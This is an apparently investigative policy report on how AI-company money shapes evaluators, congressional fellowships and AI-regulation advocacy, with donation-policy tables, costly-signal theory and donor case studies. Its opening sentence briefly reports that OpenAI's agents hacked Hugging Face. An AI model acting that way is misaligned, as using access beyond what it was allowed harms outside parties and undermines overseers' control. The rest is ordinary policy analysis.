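Redwood Research is a weaker counterexample. Coefficient gave it $36.6 million in November 2025. After OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, Redwood's chief scientist spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating with two METR researchers, according to TNW. This was serious outside scrutiny, but OpenAI is Anthropic's rival, so it doesn't show how Redwood would treat Anthropic.

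### Fellows in Congress

Funders can also pay for people who work inside government. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a nonprofit that pays fellows to work on technology policy in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. Critics said the programme drew legislators' attention away from present harms and towards speculative catastrophes. They also worried that it would encourage licensing rules that suited leading companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic, which had ties to Open Philanthropy. Horizon answered that it doesn't pursue particular policies.

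That December, Politico reported that Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and others were also supporting AI fellows in Congress, through the American Association for the Advancement of Science. Concerns about the independence of Open Philanthropy's fellows apply at least as strongly to these fellows, since the companies would have to obey the laws their fellows might help write.

Congressional offices like such programmes because they have few technical experts and the fellows cost them nothing. The fellows answer to the offices that host them, and there is no public evidence that one has changed a bill to suit a funder. A subtler risk is that a legislator who relies on a single AI expert will tend to share that expert's worries. Researchers could measure this effect by comparing how the AI bills an office sponsors change after a fellow arrives with how they change over the same period in similar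 offices that have no fellow.

Anthropic's own fellowship programme, Claude Corps, places fellows at charities instead of in Congress. Gamboa reports that Anthropic will decide after the first year whether to continue the programme. Until then, a charity that hopes to keep its fellows has a reason not to criticise the company.

### When staff fund their employer's evaluators

Anthropic's safety policy of February 2026 recommends that independent bodies review AI companies' safety claims, and requires those bodies to have no financial interest in Anthropic. But Karnofsky, who led the policy's drafting, has acknowledged that many employees know people in the AI safety community and "could be a major source of donations" to potential reviewers, Transformer reported.

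Suppose an evaluator has a budget of $10 million, $4 million from Anthropic's staff. If the evaluator publishes a harsh report on Anthropic's next model, some donors may stop giving, and if the report lowers Anthropic's share price, the others would have less to give. The evaluator's director would know this before writing the report, even if no donor made a threat.

Leif Wenar, a philosopher at Stanford, told Transformer that paying people to hold you accountable is always risky, and that companies will struggle to resist competitive pressure unless the whole industry is held accountable. But he said he would be very enthusiastic about Anthropic's employees spending their money on improving their own industry, because they understand it better than almost anyone. Employees' views can also differ from their employer's. An engineer who fears that Anthropic is moving too fast might give to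 an evaluator because it is strict.

Refusing staff donations would not make evaluators fully independent. Many of their employees already share a worldview with Anthropic's staff, and evaluators need the companies' cooperation to test unreleased models.

### What recipients will accept

Evaluators and other AI groups have very different rules on donations.

| Recipient | Money from AI companies | Money from their staff | Changes found |
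|---|---|---|---|
| METR | Refused | Refused, if from frontier companies | Stricter than before |
| Epoch AI | Accepted | No rule found | None |
| Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, Transformer's publisher | Refused from frontier developers | Not currently accepted | None |
| Center for AI Safety, FAR.AI, Machine Intelligence Research Institute | No rule found | No published policy as of March 2026 | None |

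METR has considerably tightened its rules on gifts from people at AI companies. Its founder, Barnes, once wrote in *ElizabethBarnes's Quick takes* that METR was open to gifts from individual employees of AI companies, excluding senior decision-makers, as long as such gifts made up less than half of its funding. By March 2026, METR was telling Transformer that it refused money from AI companies, their executives and anyone it worked with directly on major risk decisions, and that it was usually stricter in practice. As of August, its donation page rules out all gifts "made by or at the direction of frontier AI company employees".

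The words "at the direction of" also rule out grants that an employee recommends through a donor-advised fund. But METR would have to find out who recommended such a grant, and the fund might not disclose this.

The rule covers employees but not investors, so METR can still accept Tallinn's money. METR also lists pooled funds among its supporters, including Longview Philanthropy's. An Anthropic employee could give to such a fund, and its managers could then choose to pass some of the money to METR. There is no public evidence that this has happened.

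METR takes no money from AI companies but makes heavy use of free access to their models. That saves it money, and a company could withdraw the access after a critical report. Barnes admitted that METR was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives". Epoch AI's policy creates a more direct conflict, because a company that pays for its research can stop paying. Readers who know about Epoch's funding can at least take it into account. Donors and readers have to ask groups without a published policy about their funding.

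### Which safeguards have evidence behind them?

Disclosure is the most common safeguard, but voluntary disclosure works badly. Of the social media papers that Bak-Coleman and colleagues studied, 49% had company ties, but only 20% had ties that could be identified from the text. Of the 227 papers that declared no competing interests, 42% had ties that the journals' rules covered. The researchers found no clear sign that disclosure was improving. Their search probably missed many ties, because other public sources showed only 14% of the years of company funding listed on journal editors' CVs.

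Compulsory records are more useful. Bertrand and colleagues could study corporate foundations only because those foundations have to list their grants on tax returns. They couldn't trace gifts companies made directly. Marianne Bertrand called transparency the minimum remedy in the American Economic Association's *Research Highlights Podcast*. Her study is evidence that public records help outsiders detect influence, but it didn't test whether they also reduce it.

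The Cochrane review is the main evidence for refusing a company's money, and it supports METR's rule for groups that test a company's products. The review doesn't establish how strict that rule should be, for example whether a group should refuse money from all employees or only from executives. METR's old limit of 50% may have been sensible, but there is no good evidence for that number. Having several donors should also help, though less if they all made their money from the same company.

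There is promising evidence from medicine for publishing research plans in advance. Robert Kaplan and Veronica Irvin (2015) compared large heart disease trials from before and after 2000, when researchers began to register their main outcome publicly before starting. The share that found a significant benefit fell from 57% to 8%, though other changes over the same period may explain part of the drop. An AI evaluator could likewise publish its tests and pass marks before it sees a model, leaving out details that would help someone cheat or build a weapon.

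Company control over publication is a related danger. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025) warns that company scientists who see results first can quietly change or abandon a project. A contract that lets the evaluator publish without the company's permission would address this, at least for studies that have already started. The paper also suggests that journals audit old papers for undisclosed company ties and that reporters routinely ask scientists about company funding. Both are inexpensive enough to try, but the paper doesn't test them.

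The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight* cites calls for governments to adopt binding rules on conflicts of interest, based on experience with tobacco, drug and oil companies. Such rules could require congressional offices to name whoever pays a fellow working on an AI bill. They would do little about a funder that simply supports groups it agrees with. The main remedy for that is money from donors who disagree with the funder, but groups that want to halt AI development have few such donors.

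## How can substantive support be told from rhetorical endorsement?

Disclosure and conflict-of-interest rules help people judge the groups that take AI money. Judging the donors is a separate problem, because a leader who wants strong AI rules and one who only wants to look responsible can make the same speech. For example, OpenAI (2026) says in its policy principles that it will "resist the potential of this technology to consolidate power" in a few hands. A company with no such intention could publish the same sentence without spending anything.

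### What a costly signal shows

Economists and political scientists call an action a costly signal if it would be too expensive for someone who didn't mean it. Suppose two founders, Ada and Ben, both say they want compulsory audits of AI models. Ada means it, and every dollar she gives to a campaign for audits is worth $1.25 to her because it makes an audit law more likely. Ben doesn't care about audits. Supporting audits in public would earn either founder goodwill worth $5 million, through friendlier legislators and easier hiring.

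| Action | Ada's net gain | Ben's net gain | Who does it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Make a speech | $5m | $5m | Both |
| Give $4m to the campaign | $5m + $5m − $4m = $6m | $5m − $4m = $1m | Both |
| Give $20m to the campaign | $5m + $25m − $20m = $10m | $5m − $20m = −$15m | Only Ada |

A legislator who thought each founder was equally likely to be sincere or insincere would still think so after the speech or the $4 million gift. Only the $20 million gift distinguishes the sincere founder from the insincere one, because it costs more than the goodwill it buys is worth. The value of that goodwill depends on the donor. If Ben's company were about to sell shares to the public, goodwill might be worth $30 million to him, and he would give the $20 million too.

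Michael Spence set out the economic theory in 1973, and James Fearon later adapted it to relations between states. Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, extended Fearon's work by sorting signals according to when the sender pays and whether the cost depends on what the sender does next. All four of the resulting types have equivalents in philanthropy:

- Sunk costs are gone whatever happens, like Dario Amodei's $1 million gift to a super PAC.
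- Tied-hands costs arise only if the sender breaks a promise. A founder who publicly pledges shares and then keeps them loses some reputation.
- Instalment costs are fixed but fall due later, like the payments under a signed three-year grant.
- Reducible costs come first, but the sender can recover them by keeping the promise. A donor could deposit $50 million with a trustee, who would return it as the donor paid the promised grants.

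Quek tested how credible people found each type. For the first three, a signal with a low cost was no more credible than one with no cost, and only a high cost increased credibility. Reducible costs increased credibility even when they were low, which suggests that a deposit might make a pledge more convincing. But the experiments measured only observers' beliefs, which can be wrong.

CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, applied these four types to AI in 2023. Its definition counts political and reputational losses as well as money, so a gift that angers the government can be a strong signal even if the donor can easily afford it.

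### Eight tests

Ben has several ways to get the goodwill without losing $15 million, and each suggests a test. He could announce the gift and never pay it, or promise it on terms that let him back out. If he is rich enough, he may hardly notice the cost. He could fund work that can't affect the law, or a group that would never criticise him. He could campaign for a rule his company already follows. He could also give more to the other side, and hide whichever of these facts look bad.

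| Test | Where to check | How a donor can game it |
|---|---|---|
| Has the donor paid? | Election filings, foundations' tax returns, recipients' accounts | Announce one pledge several times, or put the money in a donor-advised fund and leave it there |
| Is the promise binding? | Grant agreements, share-offering filings | Call a revocable promise a "commitment" |
| Is the gift large for this donor? | Share-offering filings, company accounts | Publicise the dollar figure without the fortune behind it |
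| Can the money help change the rules? | Grant agreements, recipients' budgets | Restrict it to harmless work |
| Is the recipient free to oppose the donor? | Grant agreements, the recipient's past criticism | Fund groups that already agree, one year at a time |
| Would the rules cost the donor money? | The bill's text, the company's products and revenue | Support rules that mainly hurt competitors, or bills that can't pass |
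| Do the donor's lobbying and other gifts agree? | Letters to legislators, federal and state filings | Oppose the rule through a trade association or a 501(c)(4) |
| Has the donor disclosed all this? | Published grant lists and agreements | Publish the flattering gifts and hide the rest |

The tests shouldn't be combined into a score out of eight, because some matter much more than others. A donor who openly pays $25 million to defeat AI rules passes the tests for payment and disclosure, but the donation is strong evidence of opposition. The tests on payment and size show how much a donor cares. Finding out which side the donor is on requires looking at what the money can buy, whom the rules would hurt and where the donor's other money goes.

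Readers could answer three of the questions in the table from grant agreements, but hardly any donor publishes them. A donor who wanted people to believe a gift was sincere could easily release the agreement.

### Calculating a net position

A donor's net position counts only money already given to support or oppose stronger AI rules, so pledges count as zero. Gifts to technical safety research also count as zero because they don't support either side.

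Gifts to parties and politicians who work on many issues are hard to classify, so the table gives two versions. The first counts only campaigns about AI. The second also treats every known gift to a Republican group as money against AI rules. That is too harsh, since many Republicans support such rules.

| Donor | AI campaigns only | Also counting gifts to Republican groups |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | +$40m | +$40m |
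| Anthropic's seven founders | +$1m | +$0.75m |
| Greg and Anna Brockman | −$25m | −$50m |
| OpenAI Foundation | $0 | $0 |
| Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna | Unknown, probably positive | Unknown |

Tom Brown's $250,000 gift to a group that helps elect Republican senators reduces the founders' figure by a quarter. The Brockmans' $25 million gift to MAGA Inc., Donald Trump's super PAC, doubles their figure when counted in full, but only part of that money may bear on AI policy. If *w* is the share that counts as money against AI rules, the couple's net position in millions of dollars is −(25 + 25*w*), which is −$30 million when *w* is one fifth.

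The choice of *w* doesn't change which side the Brockmans' net giving has favored so far, but it could in future. If they gave $30 million to a campaign for compulsory audits, their net position would be +$5 million with none of the MAGA Inc. gift counted and −$20 million with all of it counted. A published net position is therefore useful only with a list of the gifts behind it.

Hidden gifts are a larger problem. A founder could publicly give $10 million to an AI policy institute and anonymously give $15 million to a 501(c)(4) that fights state AI laws. Public records would show only the $10 million in support of AI governance, even though the founder had given $5 million more to opposing it than to supporting it.

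### Five cases

| Test | Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | Anthropic founders' pledge | OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants | The Brockmans' political giving | Moskovitz and Tuna's grants |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paid? | Yes, by its own account | Almost all still to come | Unknown | Yes, but against AI rules | Partly; large grants take years |
| Binding? | Yes, once paid | No | Unknown | Paid gifts, yes; they withdrew a second $25m | Unknown for most grants |
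| Large for the donor? | No | Yes, if paid | No | Unknown | Yes overall; unknown for AI rules |
| Can it help change the rules? | Yes, but not through elections | Unknown | One known grant can't; others unknown | Yes, through elections | Some of it; share unknown |
| Recipient free to oppose the donor? | Unknown | No recipients named | Unknown | Disputed | In some cases |
| Would the rules cost the donor? | Some would | No rules involved | No rules involved | The money opposes such rules | Some would |
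| Consistent with lobbying and other gifts? | Mostly | Mostly | No opposing gifts found | Not with OpenAI's public calls | No opposing gifts found |
| Disclosed? | Late and in part | Terms yes, recipients no | Total yes, most recipients no | Yes | In part |

#### Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action

Anthropic has done the closest thing to Ada's $20 million gift, since it has paid an outside group, Public First Action, to campaign for rules that would bind Anthropic. The evidence for the payment comes from Anthropic's own announcements, because Public First Action doesn't have to name its donors.

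The two gifts together equal only about 0.25% of Anthropic's revenue for the first half of 2026. Investors valued the company at $965 billion in June, so if the gifts improved its reputation enough to raise that value by 0.005%, its owners would gain more than the gifts cost.

The political consequences may have been more serious. The Wall Street Journal reported that the second gift could reignite Anthropic's feud with the White House, according to PYMNTS. The military had already labelled the company a security risk. A company that only wanted goodwill could have found a safer way to get it, although opposing an unpopular industry position may also please customers and staff.

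Anthropic now wants governments to be able to slow or block dangerous models, which could cost the company far more than $40 million. Nobody outside Anthropic and Public First Action knows how much of Anthropic's money has paid for campaigning on that proposal, or whether the gift agreement lets Public First Action criticise Anthropic.

Anthropic's weakest result is on disclosure. For the two months before it revealed that its first gift couldn't pay for federal election campaigns, it was credited with taking a larger political risk than it had, whether or not it intended this.

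#### The founders' pledge

The pledge is a very weak tied-hands signal, because a founder who revoked it would face embarrassment but no lawsuit.

Until November, the founders could explain small gifts by saying they had valuable shares but little cash. That explanation is now weaker. Each founder sold about 3.4 million shares in the offering, for roughly $280 million before commissions and taxes, according to UNN's *Anthropic founders received nearly $2 billion during a record IPO*. Together they received $1.95 billion. Giving 1% of that to campaigns for AI rules would amount to $19.5 million, almost 20 times what they are known to have given so far. It is too soon to criticise them for not giving that much, but by the end of 2027 it will be fair to compare their gifts with their proceeds.

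Even full payment would not show whether founders fund AI governance and safety advocacy, because the pledge names no recipients. A founder who gave $16 billion to fight malaria would have kept the promise without revealing anything about their support for AI laws.

#### The OpenAI Foundation's resilience grants

Nobody can take the foundation's assets back for private use, so its promises are more secure than those of Anthropic's founders. It has also begun to spend money, though it is unknown how much has gone to AI resilience.

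The terms of most resilience grants are unknown. The foundation's community grants are unrestricted, but Zaremba does not promise the same for the resilience grants. Restrictions would matter more for the resilience grants because their recipients may test OpenAI's models or study the models' dangers.

None of the known grants pays anyone to campaign for AI rules, and the foundation has a financial reason not to fund such campaigns. If a new law reduced the value of its $167 billion OpenAI stake by 1%, the foundation would lose about $1.7 billion, nearly 13 times the $130 million in resilience grants. Its directors might still support such a law, since the foundation's purpose is to benefit humanity rather than to protect its endowment. Their support would be strong evidence of commitment because the foundation could lose so much money, but so far they have not given it.

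#### Brockman's giving and OpenAI's public calls

Greg Brockman's giving would pass most of the tests if the question were whether he supports lighter AI regulation. He and his wife paid $25 million, election filings name them, and Leading the Future can spend the money on campaigns. They withdrew a pledge of another $25 million, which shows that a political pledge is weak evidence of support until it is paid. The gift is hard to compare with his wealth because OpenAI's share-offering filing, which should list his stake, is still confidential.

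OpenAI argues that none of this reflects on the company. *Our views on AI policy and political advocacy* says people should judge OpenAI's policy views "by what we say and do publicly". The company has given nothing to Leading the Future and has endorsed several state AI laws, after resisting some earlier ones.

Transformer's *OpenAI isn’t being consistently candid about Leading the Future* (2026) complicates this account. Nathan Leamer, who runs Build American AI, the nonprofit in the Leading the Future network, told Transformer in a text message in May that OpenAI was one of "four separate entities" funding his project. He later wrote that the "corporate funders all have a say". Leading the Future replied that OpenAI had never funded any group in the network and that the network's two strategists make all the decisions. OpenAI said that Chris Lehane, its global affairs chief, had been consulted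 when the super PAC started but was no longer involved.

Leamer may have been using "OpenAI" as shorthand for Brockman. No filing shows a gift from the company, though a gift to Build American AI might not appear in one. Transformer also found that the network's positions moved in the same direction as OpenAI's. Soon after OpenAI endorsed Illinois' SB 315, Build American AI did too, and Leading the Future endorsed New York's RAISE Act after spending millions against its sponsor. OpenAI may have influenced the network, or both may have noticed that opposing these laws had become unpopular.

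#### Moskovitz and Tuna's grants

Moskovitz and Tuna have the best record of giving money. Coefficient Giving has directed more than $8 billion since 2014, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*, but that total includes other donors' money and grants to causes such as global health. The amount that went to groups pressing for AI laws is unknown, so the total can't show how strongly the couple support regulation.

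Moskovitz and Tuna's transfer of their Anthropic stake to a nonprofit makes it harder to judge their sincerity by what they stand to lose. If they can't profit from the shares, a law that hurts Anthropic costs them less. Moskovitz's planned $480,000 for PauseAI Global is therefore weaker evidence of sincerity than Jaan Tallinn's support for the same group, because Tallinn still owns his Anthropic shares. But the transfer also gives Moskovitz and Tuna less reason to protect the company, so they may be better judges of AI policy. This reasoning assumes that the nonprofit is independent of them, but its name is still secret.

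### How InfluenceMap scores climate lobbying

Climate researchers have more experience with this problem. InfluenceMap, a think tank, compares what companies say about climate policy with what they tell officials. According to its *LobbyMap Methodology*, analysts collect up to several hundred pieces of evidence on each company, such as letters to regulators, statements by chief executives and press reports. They score each piece from −2, for opposing a policy, to +2, for strongly supporting it or asking for something stricter. A statement that supports a policy but attaches major conditions that would weaken it scores −1.

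InfluenceMap combines the scores into a single score from 0 to 100, giving more weight to positions on specific policies than to general statements about the need for action, and more to recent evidence than to old evidence. A second score covers the company's trade associations. A group counts for more if the company sits on its board and for less if the company has publicly disagreed with it. A separate intensity score measures how active the company is, whichever side it takes. Companies that are barely active get no score, so silence doesn't count as support.

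A rough version for OpenAI might look like this:

| OpenAI's position | Score |
|---|---|
| Opposed California's SB 1047 (2024) | −2 |
| Asked California to accept other safety agreements in place of its own rules (2025) | −1 |
| Endorsed Illinois' SB 315 (2026) | +1 |
| Asked California to make SB 53 stricter (2026) | +2 |

The simple average is 0, but the average for 2026 alone is +1.5. InfluenceMap's method would give a result between the two because it gives more weight to recent evidence. Brockman's gifts wouldn't change the result much, since the method mainly scores positions rather than money. The eight tests have the opposite weakness, since they could miss a company that gives nothing to campaigns but quietly persuades a legislature to weaken a bill.

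InfluenceMap's approach is harder to use for AI because there is no agreed standard to score against. For climate policy, InfluenceMap relies on the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations' climate science body, and on proposals from governments trying to meet the Paris Agreement. No scientific body has comparable authority on which AI laws are needed, and using the White House's position as the standard would give high marks to campaigns against state AI laws.

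InfluenceMap stops using a government's proposals as its standard if that government has rejected the Paris Agreement. It also avoids proposals that industry has already significantly changed. AI researchers could borrow the second rule and score companies against a bill as first introduced. The scores would measure how far each company supported that bill, but not whether the bill was good.

Both methods miss what companies do in private. InfluenceMap acknowledges that it can't see undisclosed meetings or payments, and that its scores don't measure how much one company affected a particular decision.

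### Sincere donors can fail

A leader may have good reasons for not giving to campaigns for AI rules. Some think technical research will prevent more harm than laws, and others own shares they can't yet sell. Federal contractors are also banned from making election contributions, so a company like Anthropic can't show political support in the most expensive way, even if it wants to.

Failing a test of sincerity, such as paying for a campaign, should count for less as evidence than passing it. Suppose half of the leaders who praise AI rules are sincere, and that 60% of the sincere ones but only 10% of the others would pay for a campaign. A leader who pays is then 86% likely to be sincere, and one who doesn't pay is still 31% likely to be sincere. These percentages are invented, but the 31% figure would stay well above zero under any reasonable assumptions.

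Sincere donors may also fail the disclosure test because they give anonymously to avoid retaliation or requests from fundraisers. Secrecy makes a gift impossible to check, but it also means the donor gets no public goodwill from it. If some of the roughly $55 million in anonymous money behind Public First Action turned out to come from AI company leaders, it would be stronger evidence of sincerity than the same amount announced publicly, as long as the donors hadn't privately mentioned their gifts to politicians they wanted to impress.

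### Self-interested donors can pass

An insincere leader can still have reason to donate, because the goodwill can be worth more than the gift costs, or because the donor can profit from rules that hurt competitors more than they hurt the donor. If 40% of insincere leaders would also pay for a campaign, instead of 10%, then a leader who pays is only 60% likely to be sincere. Leaders of the largest AI companies may have such reasons to donate, because their companies are so valuable that even a $40 million gift is cheap.

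A bigger donation would be better evidence of substantive support only if it were large relative to the company's resources. Support for a rule that hurts the donor more than its competitors would be stronger evidence, since neither a desire for public goodwill nor a desire for competitive advantage would explain that well. A company could also commit itself before it knows whom a rule will hurt. For example, it could sign a five-year grant to a group that campaigns for regulators to have the power to block dangerous models, with no right to cancel the grant if a regulator blocks one of the company's own models.

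Legislators don't always need to know a donor's motive. Whether audits catch dangerous models doesn't depend on who paid for the campaign to require them. Motive matters more when legislators are relying on a company's continued support, because a company that backs a rule for profit will probably oppose it once it stops being profitable.

The Campaign Legal Center's objection to unlimited political spending by a few rich donors applies even when the donors are sincere. A donor could pass all eight tests and still have far more say over AI laws than an ordinary voter. The watchdog's main remedy is to end the legal rules that let companies and billionaires spend without limit on elections.
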